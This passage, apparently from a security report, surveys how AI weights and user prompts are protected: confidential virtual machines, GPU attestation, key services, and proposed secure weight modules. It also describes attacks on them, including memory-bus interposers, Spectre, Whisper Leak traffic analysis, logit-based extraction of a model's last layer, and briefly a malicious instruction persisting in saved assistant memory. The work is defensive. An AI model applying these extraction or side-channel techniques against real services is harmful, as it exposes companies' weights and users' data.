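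The review found no easy way to steal prompts, but found smaller weaknesses. Under certain conditions, an attacker might use the timing of messages to identify users despite the relays. A tool for investigating crashes also displayed programs' error messages, which would expose any user data in them. Google replied that its systems automatically remove such data and that traffic from many users makes the timing attack difficult.

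The consultants did not have permission to use Google's internal crash system, so they watched by screen share as Google made three programs crash and showed that none saved a copy of its memory. They also did not review the AMD-based platform that isolates several of the servers. Their findings are therefore better evidence about the design than about every machine running it.

Google has continued to change the hardware. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported on Google's first confidential TPU, an AI accelerator that works alongside AMD processors. The 2025 version relied on what Google called a hardened TPU platform, with protections comparable to those of a typical confidential computing system.

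### Saved memory that has to last

PCC and the first version of Private AI Compute both protect users partly by forgetting what they were told. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations cannot do that. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a way to keep saved memory in the cloud. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, describes the planned process:

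1. Google stores each user's notes in a separate encrypted database. Only the user's devices hold the keys.
2. When the model needs the notes, the device opens an encrypted connection to an enclave, an isolated area of a server that the rest of the machine should not be able to read.
3. The enclave temporarily decrypts the notes and processes the request.
4. It adds any new notes, encrypts everything again and saves it.

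An attacker who stole a login for this database would get only encrypted files. The files would remain after a server restarted, but the server could not decrypt them without a user's device.

The notes are still readable inside the enclave while the model uses them. An attacker who hijacked the software there could read information each user had built up over months or years as they started new sessions, whereas a break-in to a stateless service exposes only what users send in their current requests. A malicious instruction saved among the notes could also survive a restart and affect later conversations. Encryption alone does not stop the storage system from returning an old copy of the notes, so the device or the enclave needs a way to recognise the latest one.

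Google plans to let devices verify the server software before they send personal data. When it announced the plan, it published a tamper-proof record of that software and the results of an independent audit. This should reduce users' dependence on Google's internal checks. Pogorelec's examples, such as continuing a task from smart glasses on a laptop, are possible uses, not features people can buy yet.

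sol pbc's service instead keeps the saved journal on the user's own device, and the app sends the server only what the model needs for a request. An attacker on the server cannot get the rest of the journal, but the user needs a device that can store and search it. Google's approach suits people who move between several devices. Both designs protect prompts and saved memory, but neither protects the weights beyond what the server itself provides.

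### OpenPcc: a similar service on ordinary hardware

PCC's original version works only on Apple's hardware, and Private AI Compute depends on Google's. *OpenPcc* describes an open-source prototype that combines an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, which other companies can buy. Its threat model covers a cloud provider or administrator who tries to read prompts and answers. The prototype runs Llama-3 8B, whose weights Meta has published, so the experiment did not test whether the system can keep weights secret.

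The model runs inside a confidential virtual machine. An Intel service checks attestation reports from the processor and the GPU, then signs a single token that covers both reports and the server's public key. The user's software checks this token before it encrypts the prompt. The company running the AI service therefore relies on Intel to vouch for its hardware, whereas Apple vouches for its own in the original PCC.

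Getting the token took about 2.03 seconds, which would be a noticeable delay if every request needed a new one. The gateway in front of the server can instead reuse a token for up to five minutes. The user's software takes another 1.53 milliseconds to check it. If *N* requests share a token, the average cost per request is

2,032 ÷ *N* + 1.53 milliseconds.

With 100 requests this is about 21.9 milliseconds, and with 1,000 it is about 3.6.

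*OpenPcc* compares the complete system with the same serving software without hardware protection. The tests used 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests:

| Measurement | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Time until the first token, median | 6.73% |
| Time until the first token, worst case | 28.9% |
| Speed of producing later tokens, median | 3.78% slower |

The relative slowdown was largest for a single request with a very short prompt, because processing took so little time that fixed delays made up a larger share of the total. With the longest prompts and 64 simultaneous requests, the first token took 2,722 milliseconds instead of 2,700. By comparison, THOR, a system that computes on encrypted data and so does not require trust in the server's hardware, produces about 0.2 tokens a second.

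These results suggest that private inference need not be slow, at least for a small model on one GPU. The user's software ran on the same physical machine as the server in the tests, so the measurements exclude most network delays. Larger models need several GPUs, and *OpenPcc* leaves open how a single token should cover all of them and the connections between them.

The prototype also lacks some of the protections that the paper's comparison table lists for OpenPcc. It starts from a standard Debian image that outsiders cannot yet reproduce, and it has no relay to hide users' internet addresses. The user's software also accepts an Intel processor whose security status is "OutOfDate", so a server could pass the software's check while missing security updates.

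## Can weights stay secret from a hostile host operating system?

Apple's expanded service and the OpenPcc prototype both run models in confidential virtual machines to protect users' prompts from the host. An AI company could use the same hardware to hide its weights from a cloud company's staff, or from an attacker who has taken over the host. It would still have to protect the weights from software inside the virtual machine and from anyone who can attach equipment to the server's memory.

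### How the processor shuts out the host

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor divides the memory among the virtual machines and can read all of it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two main technologies for confidential virtual machines, change this in four ways:

- The processor creates an encryption key for the virtual machine and keeps it in protected registers. As Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, no software can read that key, whatever its privileges.
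- It encrypts data on the way to main memory and decrypts it on the way back.
- The hypervisor still allocates memory, processor time and devices, but if it reads the virtual machine's memory it gets only encrypted data. The processor also tries to stop it from overwriting that memory or swapping parts of it around.
- The processor measures what the virtual machine contains at launch and signs the result with a key that AMD or Intel has certified.

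Keeping weights secret in a confidential virtual machine requires trusting the processor, its firmware and its maker, but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or their administrators. The host can still shut the virtual machine down and see the pattern of its memory accesses, which may leak information through side channels.

The processor's encryption does not cover the GPU, so NVIDIA added a confidential computing mode, starting with the H100. In this mode, the GPU has its own identity key and attestation. It sets up an encrypted connection with the confidential virtual machine, decrypts the weights only inside its own memory, and blocks the host from reading that memory. It also disables debugging features that could reveal what it is calculating.

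These barriers can have bugs. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 on Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. The motherboard's firmware is supposed to lock the memory-routing settings once the machine has started. A malicious host could skip that step and use a second flaw to read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted because cloud companies control it, so SEV-SNP failed against an attacker it was designed to stop.

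### From encrypted storage to the accelerator

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes how an AI company could deliver weights to a server it does not trust. The design assumes an attacker controls everything outside an enclave, the protected area where the model runs. An enclave can be a whole confidential virtual machine or something smaller.

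1. The AI company encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays in a key service.
2. It puts the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage.
3. Programs on the untrusted host start the enclave, fetch the encrypted weights and carry the enclave's messages.
4. The enclave sends the key service the encrypted data key with its attestation. If the attestation passes, the key service returns the data key in a form that only this enclave can read.
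5. The enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator and sends them.
6. The accelerator decrypts them in its own memory.

In this version the weights are briefly readable in the processor's part of the enclave. This would not happen if the accelerator could obtain the data key itself, and the host would then only pass along encrypted files. If the accelerator has no confidential mode, the enclave can take exclusive control of it, but the weights then cross the connection between them unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this option "not airtight".

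The AI company also has to decide where to run the key service. The cloud company's service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the AI company's administrator account there could edit the access rules and decrypt the weights. The AI company can instead run the service on its own machine, if it can secure that machine and check attestations correctly. It can also run the service inside an enclave, which RAND's advice for SL4 and SL5 effectively requires. This is hard to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service may have to keep its keys in memory and never shut down.

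Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design the company was working on. Most of the inference server, which changes often, stays outside the protected area. A small loader in a separate virtual machine decrypts the weights and appears to the rest of the server as a "virtual accelerator". The loader runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed and Anthropic's build server has then signed.

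That version would not have kept the weights secret from a hostile host. Anthropic said the features needed to share encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so for now it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. It called the work early research and did not commit to a particular design.

### What could go wrong with this design

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish systemic risks, which come with the hardware and software that everyone buys, from introduced risks, which a company creates when it builds its own system.

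| Type | Source of the risk | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic | Processor, hypervisor or enclave software | A flaw lets the host read protected memory or forge an attestation |
| Systemic | Accelerator | The host reads its memory or turns debugging back on |
| Systemic | Suppliers | Someone plants a flaw before delivery |
| Systemic | Cryptography | Someone breaks an algorithm or steals the key behind the attestations |
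| Introduced | Enclave program | A bug in the code that reads incoming data lets an attacker run commands inside |
| Introduced | Start-up settings | The key service sends the data key to an enclave in debug mode, which the host can read |
| Introduced | Network traffic | The host impersonates the key service because the enclave checks certificates badly |
| Introduced | Key service | Its rules are too broad, or too many people can edit them |
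| Introduced | Retired software | An attacker starts an old enclave with a known flaw, and the key service still accepts it |
| Introduced | Stored copies | A thief keeps the encrypted weights until a way to decrypt them appears |
| Introduced | Build environment | An attacker adds code that leaks the weights |

The size of the weights is also a problem, because encryption methods limit how much data one key can safely protect. AES-GCM, one of the methods the paper mentions, can encrypt at most about 68.7 gigabytes per message. A company with two terabytes of weights would have to split them into at least 30 messages, each with a different starting number, because reusing one with the same key can reveal information about the weights.

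### The guest operating system still sees everything

A confidential virtual machine normally contains a complete guest operating system, with its own kernel, network code and GPU driver. The processor decrypts memory for whatever runs inside the virtual machine, so **the guest kernel can read the weights and prompts as an ordinary server's kernel can**. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest's network code or GPU driver gets the same access as on an unprotected server.

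| What the attacker controls | Can the attacker read the weights? |
|---|---|
| Host operating system or hypervisor | No, unless the hardware or firmware has a flaw |
| Guest kernel | Yes |
| Inference program in the guest | Yes |
| Front end in the guest | Only if the guest's access policy allows it or the attacker can get past its kernel |

Memory encryption therefore does not replace mandatory access control or reproducible builds. An SELinux policy inside the guest can still keep a hijacked front end away from the weights, and encryption stops the host's administrator from bypassing that policy by reading the guest's memory from outside. Attestation identifies the guest software, and a reproducible build links that software to reviewed source code. If the approved software contains a function that sends the weights to another server, memory encryption will not prevent the leak. Gloria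 Z makes the same point about users' data.

NVIDIA says that with its confidential computing, "not even the system's builders" can look at users' chats. This is true only if the builders have not built a way to read chats into the guest software, and the GPU cannot check whether they have.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the build as a matter of trust, because a company that builds the enclave program alone could hide a function in it. The AI company could not rule out that the cloud company's build copies the weights, and the cloud company and users could not rule out that the AI company's build copies prompts. With a reproducible build, it doesn't matter who produces the published file.

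Such a build usually compiles the program, makes a container image and packages that as an enclave image, and all three steps have to be reproducible. The container step may be the hardest, since very few public container images are reproducible without changes. Where a reproducible build is impractical, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the binary with the source code, or using a program that a third party has built and checked. They also recommend starting from an empty container image and adding only what the program needs, which leaves less code for an attacker to exploit.

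The host can also attack the guest through the information it supplies. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe its hardware. These tables can include small programs, which the guest kernel runs with access to all the guest's memory, including the encrypted parts. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by a developer at a company that uses confidential computing, describes an attack called BadAML that uses such programs. The security company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on AMD hardware. Intel's start-up firmware can measure the tables, but according to the post, Google's cloud published no signed values to compare with the measurements. A key service that did not check the tables could approve a virtual machine whose kernel was about to run the attacker's code.

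### How much speed does the protection cost?

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model, ran within 0.2 per cent of its normal speed on NVIDIA's B300. The delays come from the link between the virtual machine and the GPU. Serving software normally sends data to the GPU while the GPU is still calculating, and runs several transfers at once. In confidential mode, a program's transfers run one at a time, so software designed to overlap them has to wait.

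Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with confidential computing on and off, on one server with NVIDIA B200 GPUs and an Intel processor with TDX. With careful configuration, the protected system handled 1 to 3 per cent less work. Standard serving software lost 30 to 40 per cent, which they attribute to avoidable settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has a commercial interest in a low figure, but the B300 results and OpenPcc's small slowdown on an H100 also suggest that the loss can be small.

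Asad and Grunseid identify two sources of slowdown in confidential mode. The first is a fixed delay each time the processor gives the GPU work. If this delay added 0.5 milliseconds to each step, a 5-millisecond step for one user would take 10 per cent longer, but a 40-millisecond step for a large group of users would take only 1.25 per cent longer. The second is the encryption of traffic between GPUs, which confidential mode also performs. This slowdown grows with the amount of traffic, so it matters most for models too large for one GPU.

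Loading weights also takes longer, because all of them have to cross the encrypted link. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which switching between models took longer with the protection on. The delay would hardly matter for a service that keeps one model loaded for weeks.

### Four physical attacks on memory encryption

A server's main memory is on removable modules, so a person can reach the wires that carry data between the modules and the processor. Between December 2024 and October 2025, researchers published four attacks that exploit this.

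| Attack | Hardware | Equipment cost | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | AMD SEV-SNP | Under $10 | Faked attestations and put backdoors into protected virtual machines |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | $50 | Read and changed memory that SGX was protecting, and corrupted or replayed encrypted memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted a signing key and forged attestations |
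| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

DDR5 is the newer type of memory. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a virtual machine. TDX's attestations still depend on an SGX enclave that Intel supplies.

In BadRAM, the attacker alters a small chip on a memory module so the module appears larger than it is. Two addresses can then lead to the same place in memory, which lets the attacker overwrite protected data. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* reports that the flaw received only a medium severity rating because most attackers would find it hard to get the necessary access. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory modules when the server starts.

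Battering RAM gets past that kind of check with an interposer, a small circuit board between the memory and the processor. According to The Hacker News, the board behaves normally during start-up, then redirects protected addresses when the attacker flips a switch. Intel (2025) confirmed that the researchers could read and write any SGX-protected memory.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. They work because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them later without learning the encryption key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail.

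In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their interposer from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They had to modify the host's kernel, so an attacker needs control of the host as well as physical access. They used the key from a fully updated Intel machine to sign false attestations for software running without any protection. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran GPU work outside the protected environment.

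Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version can protect up to a terabyte, which large models need. Chuang and colleagues say more research is needed to apply the stronger encryption to that much memory.

### The makers' replies, and what they mean for weights

AMD and Intel do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a response to TEE.fail, says the company plans no fix because such attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits several of the Battering RAM researchers, gives the same answer. Intel (2025) said TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that these attacks were out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues,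 Intel also indicated that a microcode update could not repair the memory encryption in current processors.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced updates as an extra layer of defence against a flaw that required physical access to exploit. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can replace.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. The equipment costs at most $1,000, the budget RAND assumes for its weakest class of attacker, so the main obstacle is physical access to the server. Large cloud companies have guards, cameras and biometric locks, which should stop almost any outsider. These measures are less certain to stop an employee who repairs servers, or a state that can recruit one.

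An attacker may be able to steal weights without entering the AI company's data centre. An attestation normally shows that a processor is genuine, but not where it is. An attacker could buy a server with the same type of processor, extract its attestation key at home and use it to forge an attestation with the approved measurements. A key service that accepted any genuine Intel processor would then send the attacker the decryption key for the weights. The attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted weights, which is one reason to guard them even though they are encrypted.

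The AI company can close this route by listing the individual processors it trusts and refusing all others. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of the technology are already adopting such lists or checking that the hardware is in a known cloud. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware in Private Cloud Compute serves a similar purpose. Intel has also published a way for a data centre's operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools were not yet available when the post on physical integrity appeared. These measures do not stop an insider who can attach an interposer to a server on the list.

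RAND's advice for SL4 and SL5 is to use enclaves protected against physical attacks. Since AMD and Intel exclude these attacks from their threat models, an AI company cannot follow it just by buying their processors.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

The SL5 draft standard of March 2026 would give the accelerator its own defences, so that the weights stay secret even if the host or its processor fails. Thiergart and colleagues ask for the following on machines that hold the most sensitive weights:

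| Requirement | What the accelerator must do | Attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and attestation | Hold a key built in during manufacture, and prove which firmware it started | Substituting a fake or altered accelerator |
| Memory isolation | Deny the host access to protected memory, using settings that only the accelerator controls | Reading GPU memory from a hijacked host |
| Signed code | Run only signed firmware and signed programs, down to the individual operations of a model | Loading a program that copies the weights |
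| Encrypted links | Encrypt everything it sends to other accelerators | Tapping the connections between chips |
| Tamper protection | Detect physical interference and, where necessary, erase its data | Probing the parts where data is unencrypted |

The accelerator must also block the host's access to accelerator memory before decrypting incoming data, and finish encrypting the results before restoring that access. Otherwise the host could read the unencrypted data.

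Current products do not provide enough protection. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected environment on the main processor, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection may also defeat the GPU's. Thiergart and colleagues add that the threat models of commercial products exclude physical attacks. AI companies cannot add the missing features later, because chip makers must build them into the silicon. The draft therefore tells companies to negotiate with manufacturers during chip design and then test a sample of the finished chips. It leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for its 2028–2029 target.

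### When permitted operations combine into a leak

Checking the signature on every operation may not keep data secret if the host can choose the order in which operations run. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack, in which each operation is approved and harmless on its own, but a particular sequence leaks secret data.

A simplified example shows how this could happen. A layer of a language model multiplies a grid of weights *W* by a list of numbers *x*. Suppose *x* has a 1 in position *i* and a 0 everywhere else. Then

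*Wx* = column *i* of *W*.

In normal use, the result of a multiplication goes through many more layers before it affects an answer. But a hostile host that could order the accelerator to multiply and then return the result immediately would receive a column of the weights. It could copy a grid of 8,192 columns with 8,192 such requests. The multiply and return operations would both have valid signatures because the model needs them.

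The draft suggests two remedies:

- **Checking the sequence.** The accelerator's firmware runs operations only in an approved order. It would refuse to return a result straight after the first multiplication.
- **Fusing the operations.** Developers combine many small operations into a few larger programs, called fused kernels. (A kernel here is a program for the accelerator, not the core of an operating system.) The host never gets a chance to intervene between the steps. Someone has to verify that none of these programs leaks data, either alone or in combination with the others.

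Sequence checking needs the chip maker's cooperation because it changes the firmware. An AI company could write fused kernels itself, but the software would probably be more complicated. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether either remedy is practical for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into how models work. Such research may be especially difficult because it often needs the intermediate results that a fused kernel hides.

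### Taking the operating system out

*Ascend-CC* (2024) presents a system, built on Huawei's Ascend 910A AI accelerator, that removes the host's processor from the trusted computing base. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, decrypts the model and data, and checks the sequence of tasks. A hijacked host kernel can pass encrypted files to the accelerator but cannot read them. The design does not rely on SEV-SNP or TDX. The paper concludes that the system is practical for current AI workloads, but it is still a prototype on one type of chip, and its users have to trust the accelerator's hardware and firmware.

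*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a more radical proposal, the secure weight module, which is a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the calculations on them. It would have no operating system kernel, hypervisor or drivers, and would offer only a few functions, such as accepting a prompt and returning an answer. Nobody could run a program on it to copy the weights, because it would have no general-purpose instructions.

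One area of memory inside the module would hold the weights and accept them only once. Another would hold prompts, intermediate results and answers. Fixed connections between the two would let the module calculate with the weights but not copy them into the second area. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything it wasn't permitted to do.

| Design | What can read the weights during use | Status |
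|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU | Guest kernel, GPU driver, inference program, processor and GPU | On sale |
| Ascend-CC | The accelerator and its firmware | Research prototype |
| Secure weight module | The module's fixed-function hardware | Proposal |

The module's design follows Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. Gekker and colleagues think the module might be simple enough to verify with a mathematical proof, whereas an ordinary processor, with billions of transistors, is probably too complicated.

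AI companies keep changing the design of their models, and a simple chip with a fixed set of operations might not be able to run the next one. Makers would also need a way to fix mistakes in the module's firmware without letting an attacker in. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 per cent. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance that could withstand attacks by a state, and expect the complete module to be several years from production.

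The module alone would do little to protect users' privacy. An ordinary server would probably still receive prompts and fetch saved memory before passing them to the module, and that server's operating system could read them unless the server had its own protection.

The module would also have to release answers, which an attacker can train another model to imitate. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less detail with each answer, adding small random errors and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they regard the problem as unsolved for many uses of AI.

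## Which thefts remain possible when every check passes?

An AI company can still have its weights or its users' data stolen even if its SELinux policy contains no mistakes, its rebuilders agree on every checksum, and its key service accepts only servers with valid attestations. Employees need access to do their jobs, processors and networks leak information as they run, and customers have to receive answers. A thief may be able to exploit any of these without breaking a rule that the kernel enforces or running unreviewed software.

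### Authorised people and stolen logins

According to RAND, at least one leading AI model had permanently leaked by 2024, and there was a second, less clear case. The two were Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. A copy of LLaMA's weights appeared online while Meta was sending them to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. No one has reported that either leak involved breaking into an operating system.

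Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recalls another insider case, the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer on charges of sharing AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies. According to the indictment, the engineer pasted text from internal files about chips and data-centre software into a note-taking app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Terabytes of weights are too large to copy this way, but a model's architecture is much smaller. RAND points out that an engineer can memorise it, and a thief who already has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model.

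An outsider with a stolen login gets the same rights as its owner. How much either can take depends on the job:

- A researcher who may read the weight files can copy all of them.
- A database administrator can copy every user's saved memory, unless the users' own devices hold the keys.
- Someone who can change the SELinux policy can add one rule that lets another program read the decrypted weights.
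- Someone who can approve releases can change what every server runs.

The most dangerous of these thefts is by an insider who can approve new software. Suppose a release manager adds a function that hides pieces of the weights in certain answers, then approves the new version. The rebuilders' checksums match and the key service sends the decryption key, because these checks confirm only that the server is running the approved software.

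Reproducible builds still make this theft riskier. The manager has to put the function in the source code or another recorded input, where a reviewer might notice it, and the log keeps evidence of the release. Jia Tan took more than a year to reach a similar position at xz.

The simplest remedy is to give fewer people access. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of stealing the weights or losing a login to someone who does. With 500 such people, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

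1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

If 20 people have access and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 2 per cent. The 0.1 per cent is an assumption, and the cases are not really independent, because one phishing campaign can catch several people. RAND thinks companies can feasibly reduce the number of people with access, because most work with a model doesn't require free access to the complete weights. Staff can use an interface that runs the model but does not let them copy it. Companies can also require two people to approve each change and cap outgoing data.

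### What a processor gives away

A side channel is an accidental leak through the way a computer does its work, such as the time a calculation takes. Unlike Lampson's covert channels, it doesn't require a program written to send a message.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, is a well-known example. To save time, a processor predicts the result of a check and carries on before the check has finished. The attack works like this:

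1. The attacker finds a program that checks whether a requested position is inside a list, then uses the value at that position to decide where in memory to read next.
2. The attacker requests valid positions many times, so that the processor predicts the check will pass.
3. The attacker requests a position outside the list, where a secret is stored. The processor reads one byte of the secret, then reads a second location that depends on its value.
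4. The check fails and the processor discards the results. But a copy of the second location remains in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor.
5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each of the 256 possible locations. The fast one reveals the byte.

The kernel never receives a request for the secret, so SELinux cannot block the read. The original demonstration read about 10 kilobytes a second on a laptop processor. At that rate, reading two terabytes of weights would take more than six years, an 11-kilobyte prompt about a second, and a 256-bit encryption key about 3 milliseconds. That demonstration stayed within a single program, and attacks between programs are usually slower. Even so, the key to the weights is much easier to steal this way than the weights themselves.

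Processor makers and kernel developers have added defences against Spectre, though researchers keep finding new variants. Access control and verified builds help indirectly by making it harder for an attacker to run code on the same machine, which these attacks usually require. An operator can disable many of the Spectre defences for speed by putting `mitigations=off` on the Linux kernel's command line, but attestation can confirm that they are on.

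Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an AI service running in confidential virtual machines, lists timing leaks, cache leaks, and power and electromagnetic analysis among the risks the service has not eliminated. Chips give off faint electromagnetic signals as they calculate, and someone nearby with the right equipment may be able to extract secrets from those signals. Like the attacks on memory modules, this requires physical access.

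### What encrypted traffic gives away

AI services usually send an answer a few words at a time, as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece, because

encrypted size = original size + a constant.

Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, also sees when each piece arrives.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether the size and timing of encrypted replies are enough to identify what someone asked about. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the recorded sizes and timings to pick out the money-laundering conversations. For the final test, they used 20 versions of the question that were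 not used in training.

A classifier would score 100 per cent only if it ranked every money-laundering conversation above every conversation on other topics. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. Scores were lower for Google's models, at 82 to 84 per cent, and for Amazon's, at 71 to 78 per cent.

McDonald and Bar Or then estimated how well the attack would work if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic. For the same 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find at least a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. This projection is fragile because their percentages imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm among 2,300 would be a rate of more than four in 10,000, and over 95 per cent of the flagged conversations would then be unrelated. They acknowledge that they are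 extrapolating, and the test covered only one topic. An eavesdropper who watched the same person over many conversations could be more confident.

Other attacks recover text. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work in which attackers estimated the length of each token in an answer, then used a language model to guess sentences that fit. In another attack, a customer of the service timed its replies. Services often save time by storing their work on the opening words of a prompt and reusing it when a later prompt starts the same way, so an unusually quick reply can reveal that another customer recently sent the same words. Keeping a separate cache for each customer prevents this but makes replies somewhat slower.

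Defences against traffic analysis only partly work. On models that were especially hard to protect, random padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2 to 94.8, and injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Grouping tokens worked much better on most other models. OpenAI and Microsoft added padding after the researchers contacted them. Nothing on the server's operating system affects this attack, because the eavesdropper never accesses the server.

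### What queries can recover from a model

A paying customer can learn something about the weights from the model's answers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models this way, with the company's permission.

A model's last layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers, *g*, into a score for each token in the vocabulary:

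*z* = *Wg*

*W* is a grid of weights with one row per token and *h* columns, where *h* is the model's width. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. LLaMA 65B, for example, has 32,000 tokens and *h* = 8,192. Every list of scores is a combination of the same 8,192 columns, however many prompts an attacker sends. Once the attacker has collected more than 8,192 lists, each new list is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of lists at which this starts reveals *h*. The same calculation gives *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *h*-by-*h* grid of numbers.

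OpenAI's service showed only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with a fixed reference token, until they had covered the whole vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to recover the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
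| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To protect the weights, they did not try to recover the final layer of the last three models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000 in queries, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

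The final layer holds a small share of a large model's weights, about 262 million in LLaMA 65B, or 0.4 per cent of the total. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive.

The attack in Chen and Gong's *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) needs only the chosen token, not probabilities, as long as customers can still adjust the scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so earlier attacks could not recover that amount. But computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so the scores round differently depending on their size, which can change which token is chosen. With at most 52 queries, Chen and Gong could recover two original scores exactly. They also extracted the final layer of a small open model, 512 by 64 numbers, again up to an unknown grid. They assume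 the service always picks the highest-scoring token and scores do not vary between runs. A service can prevent the leak by subtracting the largest score from all of them before it applies the customer's adjustments.

Nobody has shown how to continue into the deeper layers of a production model. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) gives one reason, using a toy network. In the layer below the last, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one grid could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could reveal them. But a thief does not need the original weights if a different set gives identical answers. Companies are protected because nobody knows a practical way to calculate such a set for a large model.

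### Distillation

A rival can instead train its own model on the answers. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, people now use the word distillation for almost any training on a stronger model's output. The developer collects prompts *x* and the stronger model's answers *y*, then adjusts the weights *φ* of its own model, the student, to make those answers more likely. In symbols, it minimises

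−Σ log *p*_φ(*y* | *x*).

The stronger model's weights do not appear in this formula. The student starts with different weights and usually has a different size and design, so it could not hold a copy of them. Distillation trains it to give similar answers to the prompts in the training set, but it may behave quite differently on others.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) shows that training on a model's outputs may copy its abilities only partly. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, solved 0.76 per cent of the problems in a test of school arithmetic, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude or Gemini models. On a harder mathematics test, the same kind of training raised its score from 1 per cent to only 12 to 16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent after training on plain questions and answers.

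On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists these targets:

| Company | What the advisory alleges |
|---|---|
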